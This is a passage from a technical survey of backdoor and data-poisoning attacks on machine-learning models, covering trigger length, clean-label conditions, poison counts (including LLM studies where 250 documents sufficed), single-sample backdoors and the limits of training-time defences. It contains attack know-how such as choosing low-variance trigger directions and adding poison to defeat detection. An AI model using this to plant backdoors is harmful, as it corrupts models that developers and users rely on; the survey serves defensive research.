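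For Gaussian classes with a fixed $\rho$, they work out the trigger length $s$ that an attack needs. If a clean model's risk falls like $n^{-\gamma}$ and the poisoned learner improves at the same rate on the mixture, the overlap term must fall at least as fast for the attack to succeed. For a Gaussian, this term shrinks roughly like $e^{-s^2/(32\sigma^2)}$, so the attack succeeds if $s^2\ge 32\gamma\sigma^2\ln n$. By their lower bound, it fails if $s^2$ is below $2\gamma\sigma^2\ln n$. For $\gamma=1/2$ and $n=10{,}000$, these thresholds correspond to trigger lengths of about $12\sigma$ and $3\sigma$. The required length grows with $n$ because their definition of success compares the backdoor risk with a clean risk that keeps falling.

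Both lengths are proportional to $\sigma$, which favours triggers along the direction in which the data vary least. Wang and colleagues state that this direction minimises the risks, but they prove only that it minimises the bounds. Their simulation used 100 training points at $\rho=20\%$, with triggers of three lengths at five angles. The backdoor error was lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the class means. That was also the direction of least variance, so the simulation can't show which of the two properties lowered the error. On CIFAR-10, raising the pixel value of a square trigger from 15 to 30 (out of 255) increased the accuracy on backdoor examples from 87% to 99%.

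If the data do not vary in some direction, $h=0$ for every positive $s$, and the theorem allows an arbitrarily short trigger. These results hold for a fixed $\rho$. Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed as $\rho$ tends to zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on the learner as well as the data. For example, an attack on a classifier that takes a majority vote among the $k$ nearest training points needs more than $k/2$ poisoned points near a triggered input.

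### Poisoned examples with correct labels

The mixture bound does not cover clean-label attacks, because their training data contain no triggered inputs from classes other than $t$.

Yu and colleagues add three conditions that close the gap. Their trigger adds a pattern $P(x)$ that may depend on the input $x$. Let $F$ be the network trained on poisoned data and $G$ a network trained on clean data. Let $F_t$ and $G_t$ be the probabilities that $F$ and $G$ assign to the target label.

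- **c1:** On triggered inputs from class $t$, the average of $G_t(x+P(x))$ is at most $\epsilon_1$. The trigger therefore makes the clean network reject the correct label.
- **c2:** For any set of patterns, the probability that an input from another class receives a pattern in the set is at most $\lambda_2$ times the probability for an input from class $t$. If every input gets the same pattern, $\lambda_2=1$.
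- **c3:** The difference $F_t-G_t$ is nearly the same on the pattern alone as on the input with the pattern, with an average discrepancy of at most $\epsilon_3$.

Suppose $F$ gives the poisoned examples an average target probability of 0.98, while $G$ gives them 0.05. The difference of 0.93 must come from the poisoned training. By c3, most of this difference remains when the input is only the pattern, say 0.90. By c2 with $\lambda_2=1$, the patterns for other classes have the same distribution, so the difference is still 0.90. Applying c3 again, to triggered inputs from other classes, might leave 0.87. Since $G_t$ cannot be negative, $F_t$ averages at least 0.87 on those inputs.

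The resulting bound on the poison population error, with probability at least $1-\delta-O(1/n)$, is

$$\lambda_2\cdot O\!\left(\frac{\hat L+\text{Rad}_n}{\alpha}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n\alpha}}+\epsilon_1+\epsilon_3+\frac{\lambda_2-1}{\lambda_2}\right).$$

Here $\hat L$ is the average cross-entropy loss on the poisoned training set, $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the target class, and $\text{Rad}_n$, which usually shrinks as $n$ grows, measures how well the networks can fit random noise. The bound uses the loss rather than the error rate because the argument only works if $F$ is confident. A network that gave every poisoned example a target probability of 0.51 would make no errors on them but would pass on a much smaller difference.

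Condition c1 is hard to satisfy because the clean network has to misclassify the poisoned inputs, which still belong to class $t$. In the running example, the clean classifier $\text{sign}(x_1)$ is the true labelling function, so any trigger that satisfied c1 would change the true label and the attack would no longer be clean-label. The condition can hold for image networks because small perturbations make them misclassify images without changing what the images show.

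Yu and colleagues built triggers to meet the conditions and tested them on CIFAR-10, changing no pixel by more than 16/255. Poisoning 1% of the training images (10% of the target class) gave attack success rates of 93%, 91% and 90% on three network architectures and lowered clean accuracy by one or two points. Seven earlier clean-label attacks had success rates between 23% and 75% under the same pixel limit. The conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary. With a looser limit of 32/255, purely adversarial patterns still succeeded about 80% of the time, even though they varied a lot between images and so fitted c2 poorly.

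### A number or a share?

With exact 0-1 minimisation, one poisoned example was enough in the running example. A penalty on the weights changes this. Let the poisoned examples be $m$ copies of $(-1,a)$ labelled $+1$, where $a$ is the training strength of the trigger, and let the learner minimise the summed squared loss plus $10\|w\|^2$:

$$100(1-w_1)^2+m(1+w_1-a w_2)^2+10(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

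$$w_1=\frac{10ma^2+100-m}{11ma^2+m+110},\qquad w_2=\frac{21ma}{11ma^2+m+110}.$$

At test time the trigger adds $(0,s)$ to the input, and the attack succeeds if the score of $(-1,s)$ is positive, which means $s w_2>w_1$. For $a=s=1$ this condition becomes $12m>100$. The attack fails with $m=8$, where the weights are about $(0.835, 0.816)$, and succeeds with $m=9$, where they are about $(0.830, 0.867)$. Clean accuracy is perfect in both cases because $w_1$ is positive.

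If there are $N$ clean examples instead of 100, half in each class, the condition becomes

$$m>\frac{10N}{N+20}.$$

The right-hand side is always below 10, so ten poisoned copies are enough however large $N$ is. Minimising the average loss plus $0.1\|w\|^2$ is nearly the same problem for a training set of about 100 examples. As the set grows, however, this penalty is equivalent to one on the summed loss that grows in proportion to the set, and the attack succeeds only if the poisoned share exceeds about 8.2%. In a training set of a million examples, the attacker needs ten copies under the summed loss and about 82,000 under the averaged one. A theorem about regularised ERM therefore has to state how the penalty scales with $n$.

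The same calculation shows that a short trigger can require a lot of poison. With the summed loss and $a=s=0.1$, the attack needs 91 copies against 100 clean examples, even though the clean data never use the second coordinate. As $N$ grows, the requirement approaches 1,000 copies, so any fixed share is eventually enough, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result for unused directions. With the averaged loss, the required share stays at about 48.5% for every sample size. This does not contradict their theorem, because the penalty also keeps the clean risk above zero, and their definition then allows a backdoor risk that does not go to zero.

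Experiments on language models, which are very different from these linear examples, also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested denial-of-service backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with larger models trained on proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Attacks with 100 documents failed. At 0.00016%, the mixture bound would give no information about the backdoor unless the error on the whole mixture was also below 0.00016%.

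*SilentCall* (2026) varied the two quantities separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with four billion parameters, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. It counted a backdoor as learned if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached this rate, even with a poisoned share of 49%. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by poisoned share. The thresholds in the two studies differ by a factor of about four, so neither should be applied to another model or task.

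### One poisoned example

In the first version of *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) hypothesised that an attacker with limited knowledge can, with probability close to 1, use one poisoned example to backdoor any machine-learning model with no backdoor error and no significant harm to ordinary performance. They proved this for linear regression and linear classification, but the attacker had to estimate the mean and variance of the clean data along the chosen direction. In a later version, the attacker needs only the details of training and a radius $R$ that contains the data, and the result extends to some neural networks.

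For linear classification, the learner minimises

$$\frac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\max(0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i).$$

The attacker draws a random direction and places one example $x_p$ of length $r$ along it, labelled $+1$. Let $c$ be a number such that, with high probability, the cosine of the angle between $x_p$ and every clean training input is below $c$ in absolute value. The theorem requires

$$r>\frac12\left(ncR+\sqrt{n^2c^2R^2+\frac4C}\right),$$

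and concludes that the trained classifier gives $x_p$ a score of at least 1.

The proof is by contradiction, starting from $w\cdot x_p<1$. The penalty contributes less than 1 to the slope of the objective along $x_p$, the clean examples contribute at most $CncRr$, and the poisoned example contributes $-Cr^2$. If $r$ exceeds the bound, the total is negative, so moving $w$ in the direction of $x_p$ would lower the objective, and $w$ is not a minimiser.

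At test time the trigger adds $Bx_p$ to the input, where $B$ bounds the absolute value of the classifier's scores on ordinary inputs. An ordinary input's score is at least $-B$ and the trigger raises it by at least $B$, so the score of a triggered input is never negative.

This last step assumes that the shift can be arbitrarily large. The spam dataset in their experiments has about 2,000 training emails with 57 attributes each. For a 95% chance that a random direction satisfies the condition on every email, $c$ must be about 0.52, which makes $r$ about $1{,}000R$. Since the score of $x_p$ is at least 1, so is $B$, and the test-time trigger guaranteed to work is therefore at least 1,000 times as long as the longest email vector. The requirement grows with $n$ because the proof allows for all the clean examples counteracting the poison at once.

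A sufficiently long trigger in a random direction flips an unpoisoned linear classifier about half the time (see the section on measuring success). With the poisoned example, the direction works almost every time, and the attacker knows in advance what length is enough. A short trigger may still fail, because the theorem guarantees a score of only 1 over a length of $r$. The guarantee per unit of trigger length is therefore weaker when the poisoned example is longer.

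The running example has the same trade-off. With one poisoned copy, the penalised squared loss requires

$$s>\frac{10a^2+99}{21a}.$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of about 3.0 at $a\approx3.15$ and is about 5.2 at both $a=1$ and $a=10$. One example can therefore create a backdoor for a test trigger of length just over 3, while a unit trigger needs nine examples. If the attacker knows a direction unused by the clean data, Peinemann and colleagues' requirement falls to $r>1/\sqrt C$, which does not depend on $n$, and the guarantee holds with certainty.

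Their theorem for neural networks covers ReLU networks (whose units output zero for negative inputs) without bias terms. It assumes very wide layers, random Gaussian starting weights and limited movement of the weights during training. Without bias terms, scaling an input by a positive factor $q$ scales the output by $q$, so

$$f(x+q x_p)=q\,f\!\left(x_p+\tfrac{x}{q}\right).$$

For large $q$, the network in effect evaluates the poisoned example with a small contribution from the original input. If the output changes smoothly near $x_p$, it stays positive. This argument also requires a large shift, and it does not directly apply to inputs with a fixed range, such as pixels.

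Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets, averaging over ten random splits of each. One poisoned example gave perfect backdoor accuracy on all the classification tasks, sometimes with a modest loss of clean accuracy. The poisoned examples and test triggers were much shorter than the theorems require. On the spam data, both had length at most $R$. On CIFAR-10, where the task was to separate vehicles from animals, the poisoned example had length at most $R$, but the test trigger was about $4R$ long. Adding this trigger to an image gives a vector at least $3R$ long, which is probably longer than a completely white image, so this experiment does not show that the attack works on valid images.

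### Stronger triggers in training

When the test strength $s$ is fixed, a larger training strength $a$ can make an attack fail. In the penalised running example with $m=10$ and test strength $s=1$, the weights are about $(0.826, 0.913)$ at $a=1$ and the attack succeeds, but at $a=3$ they are about $(0.892, 0.568)$ and it fails. The attack succeeds only for training strengths between 0.6 and 1.5.

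This happens because a strongly triggered example is easy to fit. Training pushes $a w_2-w_1$ towards 1, and when $a$ is large, a small $w_2$ is enough to achieve this. The small $w_2$ then has too little effect on an input with a unit trigger. Meanwhile, $w_1$ moves back towards 0.909, its value without poison.

Flynn and colleagues prove that the same thing happens when the number of features $p$ grows in proportion to the number of examples, so that $p/n$ tends to a constant $\kappa$. Their classes are Gaussian with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix. The attacker shifts a fraction $\rho$ of the training set by $av$, where $v$ is a unit vector, and relabels it. They assume that $v$ is nearly perpendicular to $\mu$, including after multiplication by powers of the covariance matrix. Let $h_v$ and $h_\mu$ be the average components of the learned weights in the trigger and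 mean directions, that is, the averages of $v\cdot\theta$ and $\mu\cdot\theta$. For regularised squared loss,

$$h_v(a)\approx\frac{A_1a}{B_1+B_2a^2},\qquad h_\mu(a)\approx\frac{A_2+A_3a^2}{B_1+B_2a^2},$$

with positive constants that do not depend on $a$. The solution of the running example has exactly this form. The trigger component peaks at $a=\sqrt{B_1/B_2}$ and then declines, while $h_\mu$ keeps rising. For logistic loss, they show that the trigger component also has a finite peak and falls at least as fast as $(\log a)/a$ for large $a$.

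Let $\sigma$ now be the standard deviation of the classifier's score within a class, and $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{h_\mu}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \text{ASR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s h_v-h_\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

As $a$ grows without limit, $h_v$ tends to zero and the ASR falls to $\Phi(-h_\mu/\sigma)$, which is the clean error rate. In the running example, the triggered score peaks at $a\approx0.96$, slightly before $w_2$ peaks at $a\approx1.04$, because $w_1$ is rising throughout.

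Explaining the rise in clean accuracy takes a further step, because multiplying all the weights by the same factor would change $h_\mu$ and $\sigma$ together and leave accuracy unchanged. Flynn and colleagues split $\sigma^2$ into a part from the mean direction, a part from the trigger direction and sampling noise proportional to $\kappa$. If the noise is zero and the trigger part negligible, $h_\mu/\sigma$ is constant. With noise, $h_\mu/\sigma$ rises as $h_\mu$ grows. For their CIFAR-10 data, where $\kappa\approx0.32$, they calculate that the mean direction accounts for about 80% of $\sigma^2$ and the noise for about 20%. (They give the poisoning rate for this calculation as 5% in one place and 10% in another.) At those proportions, a 5% increase in $h_\mu$ raises $h_\mu/\sigma$ by only about 1%, so the gain in accuracy is small.

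In their experiments, they trained classifiers to separate airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, using about 9,600 training and 2,400 test images of 3,072 pixel values each. They poisoned 5% of the training set, about 480 images, by brightening a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the top left corner of airplane images and relabelling them as automobiles. They tried 20 trigger strengths in training, from 0 to 1.5, and kept the strength at 0.5 in testing, which brightens each colour value in the patch by about 14% of its full range. The results for logistic regression with $\lambda=10^{-4}$ matched the theory closely, both on the real images and on Gaussian data with the same means and covariance. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, for 50 epochs on each of 25 random splits. Its clean accuracy also rose with the training trigger strength, while the attack success rate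 peaked and then fell.

Flynn and colleagues prove that, with squared loss and a fixed $a$, $h_v$ is largest when the trigger points along the covariance matrix's eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, the direction in which the data vary least. The penalty and the data's variation both limit the weight in a given direction, and the limit from the data's variation is weakest in this one. The theorem covers only $h_v$, and the ASR also depends on $h_\mu$ and $\sigma$. To check the ASR, they trained ResNet-18 with triggers along 20 eigenvectors, at a strength of 0.5 in both training and testing. Low-variance directions worked best.

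Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about direction but find that longer triggers make attacks more successful. The two results are compatible, because Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and testing, whereas Flynn and colleagues hold the test trigger fixed. The penalised running example, with 100 clean examples and the summed loss, shows how much this matters:

| Training strength $a$ | Copies needed if the test strength is 1 | Copies needed if the test strength is also $a$ |
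|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 27 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 34 | 3 |
| 3 | no number is enough | 2 |

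## Stating what a training-time defence must achieve and assume

Papers use the word "defence" for several tasks, which differ in what the defender receives and has to return.

| Task | The defender receives | The defender returns |
|---|---|---|
| Test a dataset | a training set | a verdict, "poisoned" or "clean" |
| Filter a dataset | a training set | a subset with little or no poison |
| Train safely | a training set | a classifier without a backdoor |
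| Test or repair a model | a finished model, often with some clean examples | a verdict or a repaired model |
| Test an input | a finished model and one input | a decision to accept or reject the input |

Of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% deal with finished models and 33% with the training stage. This section covers the three tasks that start from a training set, and later sections cover tests of models and inputs.

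### Three formal problems

Each problem needs a set $\mathcal A$ of permitted attacks and a family of permitted data distributions. The guarantee has to hold for every attack in $\mathcal A$ and every distribution in the family.

A dataset test $g$ returns 1 for "poisoned" and 0 for "clean". It has two error probabilities:

$$\Pr[g(S)=1]\le\alpha_0\ \text{ if } S \text{ is clean},\qquad \Pr[g(S)=0]\le\alpha_1\ \text{ if } S \text{ is poisoned}.$$

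Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, combine the two error rates into one number. The dataset is poisoned with probability 1/2, and the test may be wrong with probability at most $\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ bounds the average of the two error rates, either can be as large as $2\alpha$, so a test with $\alpha=0.05$ may reject 10% of clean datasets. Assuming even odds also hides how unreliable a flag is when poisoning is rare. If one dataset in a hundred is poisoned and both error rates are 5%, only about 16% of the datasets the test flags are poisoned.

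A filter returns a subset $S'$ of $S$. A natural requirement is

$$\Pr\Big[|S'\cap S_{\text{poison}}|\le k\ \text{ and }\ |S'\cap S_{\text{clean}}|\ge(1-\nu)\,|S_{\text{clean}}|\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The limit $k$ is a count rather than a fraction because a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough for an attack. If an attacker adds 1,000 poisoned copies to the running example and a filter removes 99% of them, the attack still succeeds with the remaining ten, even against the penalised squared loss of the previous section.

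A safe learner returns parameters $\hat\theta$ that satisfy

$$\Pr\Big[R(\hat\theta)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \text{ASR}(\hat\theta,\tau)\le\varepsilon_{\text{bd}}\Big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $R$ is the population risk under the 0-1 loss. The statement has to specify whether $\tau$ is only the trigger that the attacker used or any trigger in a given set. The limit on $R$ rules out a classifier that never outputs $t$, which would have an ASR of zero. For the same reason, a filter needs a limit on how much clean data it deletes and a dataset test needs a limit on false alarms.

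### When a trigger is also a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that none of this is possible without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Anyone who inspected the training set would have found correctly labelled cats, some wearing hats. Classifiers trained on these images tended to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else.

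They also give an example that involves no tampering with the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". Earlier work found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The hat example shows that detecting poisoning from the dataset alone can be impossible. Suppose the permitted distributions include one in which some cats naturally wear hats, and another from which an attacker could produce exactly the same training sets by adding hats. A dataset test receives the same input in both cases but should output "clean" in the first and "poisoned" in the second. Its two error probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing.

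The running example has the same ambiguity, because the clean data do not determine the correct label of $(-1,1)$. Someone who knows the correct labels could resolve this ambiguity, but not the one in the hat example, where every label is correct.

The tennis ball weakness did not come from poisoned data, and the trigger succeeds just as often on a clean model, so a dataset test should return "clean". A safe learner would still have to remove the weakness if it has to resist every trigger in a set that includes tennis balls.

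Pichler and colleagues prove a stronger impossibility result, for a test that knows the clean distribution exactly. They require the clean and poisoned distributions to have a total variation distance of at least $1-\beta$, meaning that some event differs in probability by that much between them. If infinitely many different examples are possible and $\beta>0$, no test can guarantee an error below 1/2. If the number of possible examples is a large finite number $K$, the training set must contain at least about

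$$\sqrt{\beta K\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, $\beta=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.25$, this is more than $10^{900}$.

The square root comes from the number of draws needed to see the same example twice. Suppose the clean distribution is uniform over all $K$ examples and the poisoned one is uniform over an unknown fraction $\beta$ of them. Samples from the two look the same until some example repeats, which becomes likely only after about $\sqrt{\beta K}$ draws.

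Real photographs are not distributed like uniform noise, so the theorem rules out a universal test but not one designed for particular data or attacks. The bound also disappears when $\beta=0$, that is, when clean and poisoned examples never coincide. In the running example, a defender who knows that ordinary inputs always have $x_2=0$ can flag $(-1,1)$.

### Four assumptions behind existing defences

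Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, often without stating it.

| Assumption | How a defence uses it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have separable internal representations | Remove outliers among the network's internal activations | An attacker who knows the defence designs poison whose representations mix with the clean ones |
| The trigger has a particular shape or size | Look for a small pattern that changes predictions | The attacker uses a hat |
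| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Keep examples that help the model classify one another | Clean-label poison still shows the correct class, so it can help |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Combine the votes of models trained on different parts of the data | Accuracy depends on features found in only a few examples |

Voting methods turn the last assumption into certificates, which the next section covers.

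Recent proofs also rely on assumptions about trigger size. *RPP* (2026) guarantees that its method detects a poisoned example if a condition on the target class holds and the trigger's length is at least some threshold, so shorter triggers may escape detection. Methods that search for small patterns may instead miss large triggers.

### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger influences the model more than any other feature in the training set. They define a feature as a function $\phi:X\to\{0,1\}$, such as "contains a cat's ear" or "contains the trigger". Its support is the set of training examples that have it:

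$$\Phi(S)=\{(x,y)\in S:\phi(x)=1\}.$$

Now train many models on random subsets $S'$ of $S$, and let $f(z;S')$ be the margin on example $z$ of a model trained on $S'$. The output function of a feature is the average margin on examples that have it, when exactly $k$ other examples with the feature were in the training subset:

$$g_\phi(k)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\Phi(S)}\,\mathbb E_{S'}\big[f(z;S')\ \big|\ |\Phi(S')|=k,\ z\notin S'\big].$$

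The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example,

$$\text{str}_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

In one experiment, a red square was added to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the labels of those images were changed to one class, and 100,000 models were trained on random halves of the data. The average margin on poisoned examples rose with the number of other poisoned examples in the training subset, while the margin on clean examples stayed flat.

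Let $p$ be the number of examples with the trigger and $q$ the fraction of the data in each subset. The formal assumption is that, for some $\delta>0$,

$$\text{str}_{\text{trigger}}(qp)\ \ge\ \delta+\text{str}_\phi(qp)$$

for every other feature $\phi$ with a support of size $p$. They justify this by the success of the attack. The margin on triggered examples is low without poison and high with it, so it must rise steeply somewhere between $k=0$ and $k=p$.

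That steep rise need not occur at $k=qp$, though. If the learner in the running example picks the boundary furthest from the training points, the first poisoned copy creates the backdoor and further copies change nothing. With ten copies and random halves, the trigger's strength at $k=qp=5$ is therefore zero.

The same thing happened in one of their eight experiments, in which the attacker poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 of them, more than enough for the backdoor, and the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimates ranked a poisoned example above a clean one only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 99.3% with subsets of 30% of the data. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a defender would not know this. An attacker who knows the subset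 size could also cause the problem deliberately by adding more poison.

The detection guarantee uses datamodels, which are linear approximations of training. For each example $z$, a datamodel assigns a weight $w_{z,i}$ to every training example $i$, and the sum of the weights of the examples in $S'$ predicts the margin on $z$. Let $\epsilon$ bound the mean squared error of these predictions, and let $n$ be the size of the training set. For each candidate set $V$ of $p$ examples, compute

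$$\sum_{z\in V}\left(\frac1p\sum_{i\in V}w_{z,i}-\frac1{n-p}\sum_{i\notin V}w_{z,i}\right).$$

This is large if the members of $V$ raise the margins on one another more than the rest of the data does. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if $\delta>2pC\sqrt{\epsilon}\,n^{1/4}$ for some constant $C$, the set of poisoned examples is the only maximiser.

This condition is very hard to meet because a feature can be any function. For example, a competing feature could mark all but one of the poisoned examples, plus one clean example. If every poisoned example contributes equally, this feature is weaker than the trigger by a fraction of only about $2/p$, or 0.3% for 750 poisoned examples. So $\delta$ has to be tiny, and the datamodels would have to be extremely accurate. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest restricting $\phi$ to a class of valid features, but the defender must then assume which features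 are valid.

They also could not use the exact maximiser in practice, because $p$ is unknown and the problem is NP-hard. Instead, they used a greedy search, which the guarantee does not cover. They ran it from 1,000 random starting points for each of ten set sizes, scored each example by how often it appeared in the solutions, deleted the 10% of examples with the highest scores, and retrained.

The defence worked well on the attacks tested. Across eight settings on CIFAR-10, the ASR after the defence was between 0.8% and 3.6%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The table gives the ASR for four settings. Spectral signatures assumes separable representations, and inverse self-paced learning assumes that poison does not improve clean accuracy.

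| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% | 87.94 | 73.78 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Dirty-label, 5% | 96.38 | 95.40 | 0.67 | 1.44 |
| Clean-label with adversarial changes, 5% | 58.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Clean-label without adversarial changes, 10% | 50.62 | 24.72 | 26.07 | 3.42 |

Spectral signatures failed against simple dirty-label attacks, so an assumption can be false even when nobody has tried to violate it. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better than the strongest-feature method in the first three settings and lost less clean accuracy, but it let through a quarter of the triggered inputs in the last setting. The strongest-feature method also needs a lot of computation, since each experiment required training 100,000 models, which took about a day on 16 GPUs even with a small network.

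### Robust loss

Manoj and Blum take another approach and assume that the defender knows which triggers are possible. Let $T$ be this set of triggers, including the identity function, which leaves an input unchanged. The robust loss of a classifier on a dataset is

$$L_T(f,S)=\frac1{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{\tau\in T}\ \mathbf 1[f(\tau(x))\ne y].$$

An example counts as an error if $f$ mislabels it under any trigger in $T$. The population version $L_T(f,D)$ bounds both quantities that a safe learner has to control. The clean error is at most $L_T(f,D)$ because $T$ contains the identity, and the ASR of every trigger in $T$ is at most $L_T(f,D)/(1-\pi_t)$, where $\pi_t$ is again the share of inputs in class $t$.

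In the running example, let $T$ contain the identity and the trigger that adds $(0,1)$. With $m$ poisoned copies of $(-1,1)$ labelled $+1$, a classifier has to choose a label for that point. If it chooses $-1$, it gets the $m$ poisoned examples wrong. If it chooses $+1$, it gets the 50 clean negatives wrong, because the trigger moves them to the same point. The lowest possible robust loss is therefore

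$$\frac{\min(m,50)}{100+m}.$$

With $m=10$ this is 9.1%, and every minimiser has an ASR of zero. Exactly minimising the ordinary 0-1 loss on the same data always produces a backdoor.

Manoj and Blum turn this into a procedure that either returns a safe classifier or rejects the training set. It minimises the robust loss, accepts the result if the loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ and rejects the data otherwise. The true classifier $h^*$ has no robust errors on clean examples, since triggers in $T$ preserve labels, so the minimum is at most the poisoning rate $\rho$. The procedure therefore never rejects a clean dataset, and a rejection implies that $\rho>2\varepsilon$. If it accepts, the robust loss on the clean part of the data is at most

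$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\rho},$$

and uniform convergence carries this over to $D$ with an extra error of $\varepsilon$. The procedure accepts lightly poisoned datasets too, but returns a safe classifier for them. The argument covers clean-label poison as well, provided the attacker adds it to an independent clean sample.

Manoj and Blum's theorem needs a limit on the poisoning rate but does not state one. Suppose the running example has nine poisoned copies for every clean example. The backdoored classifier $w=(1,2)$ then has a robust loss of only 5%, because the clean negatives make up 5% of the data. With $\varepsilon=0.025$, the procedure would accept this classifier even though its robust loss on clean data is 50%. If we assume $\rho\le1/2$, the theorem holds with a final robust loss of at most $5\varepsilon$.

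The required number of clean examples is of order $(\text{VC}+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where VC is now the VC dimension of the class of robust losses. This dimension can be infinite even when $\text{VC}(H)$ is finite. For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, it is at most $d+1$ if $T$ consists of additive triggers from a closed, convex set that is symmetric about the origin.

A test of the approach on MNIST used a faint "X" in the top left corner as the trigger. The network was trained with adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to each training image and trains on the altered images. No pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ordinary training, the backdoor succeeded on essentially all triggered images at every poisoning rate from 5% to 30%. With adversarial training, the backdoor succeeded on at most 6% of them for every target digit and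 every rate.

The robust loss was a less clear warning sign. With 0 as the target digit, the training robust loss was 0.09 without poison, 0.13 at a poisoning rate of 5% and 0.41 at 30%. The theorem assumes that the loss without poison could reach zero. At a rate of 5%, a defender would have to notice a rise of 0.04 above an unknown baseline, and Manoj and Blum's estimates had a sampling error of up to about 0.02.

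### Filtering and robust generalisation

Many defences filter the data and then train normally. Manoj and Blum show that, under their assumptions, a safe learner must identify the poison at least indirectly.

In one direction, suppose $\rho\le1/3$, a filter keeps at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the clean examples, and some classifier has a robust loss of order $\varepsilon$ on the filtered data. Minimising the robust loss on the filtered data then gives a classifier whose robust loss on $D$ is also of order $\varepsilon$. The filter need not remove every poisoned example.

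In the other direction, suppose $\rho\le1/6$ and a learner can return a classifier with low robust loss even if a fraction $2\rho$ of its training data is poisoned. This learner can be turned into a filter:

1. Return the data unchanged if the minimum robust loss on it is already of order $\varepsilon$.
2. Otherwise, split the data randomly into two halves and run the learner on each.
3. Delete from each half the examples that the other half's classifier gets wrong.

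A safe classifier does not predict the false labels on dirty-label poison, so the last step removes most of this poison and few clean examples. The learner must tolerate more than a fraction $\rho$ of poison because one half may receive more than its share, and the proof allows for $1.5\rho$. Manoj and Blum attribute the gap between 1/3 and 1/6 to their analysis, so it may not reflect a real difference between the two problems.

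The equivalence concerns how much data the two tasks need. It extends to computation only if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently. Manoj and Blum give linear classifiers with suitable additive triggers as an example where this is possible. But dirty-label poison usually leaves no classifier with zero robust loss, and minimising even the ordinary 0-1 loss over linear classifiers is NP-hard in general when none of them fits the data perfectly.

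### Does the defender know the possible triggers?

All of these guarantees depend on $T$. Manoj and Blum assume the defender knows the exact set of label-preserving triggers available to the attacker, but not $h^*$. They suggest small additive changes to data with a large margin as a natural example.

If $T$ is too small, the guarantee can fail without warning. Suppose the defender of the running example expects a trigger of at most half the real strength, so that $T$ contains only the identity and the addition of $(0,0.5)$. The classifier $w=(1,1.5)$ correctly gives the clean negatives a negative score under the expected trigger, $-1+0.75=-0.25$, and gives the poisoned point $(-1,1)$ a score of $0.5$, which matches its false label. Its robust loss is zero on all 110 examples, so the procedure accepts it, even though the real trigger succeeds every time.

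If $T$ is too large, the procedure rejects clean data. For example, if the defender adds the trigger $(2,0)$ to $T$, it moves $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and a classifier would need to assign both labels to $(1,0)$ to have zero robust loss. Every classifier then has a robust loss of at least 50% on the clean examples.

For photographs, a limit on pixel changes excludes hats and most stickers, but a set that includes every realistic object would also include objects that change the correct label.

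A defender might instead learn to recognise the trigger from examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the rule that decides whether an input carries a trigger, which could be as complex as a writing style. If the attacker installs this rule only through the labels of the training examples, training is itself a procedure for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule with the same error rates. The attacker therefore can't protect the rule by making it too hard to learn, because the model would fail to learn it too.

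Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key was drawn to make the rule computationally hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This helps a defender only after some triggered inputs have been found, for example by investigating an earlier attack. Kaneko treats how to obtain labelled examples as a separate question. The result also requires inputs to have the same distribution in training and at test time, which excludes Flynn and colleagues' attacker, who uses a stronger trigger in training than at test time.

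### How much results depend on the test

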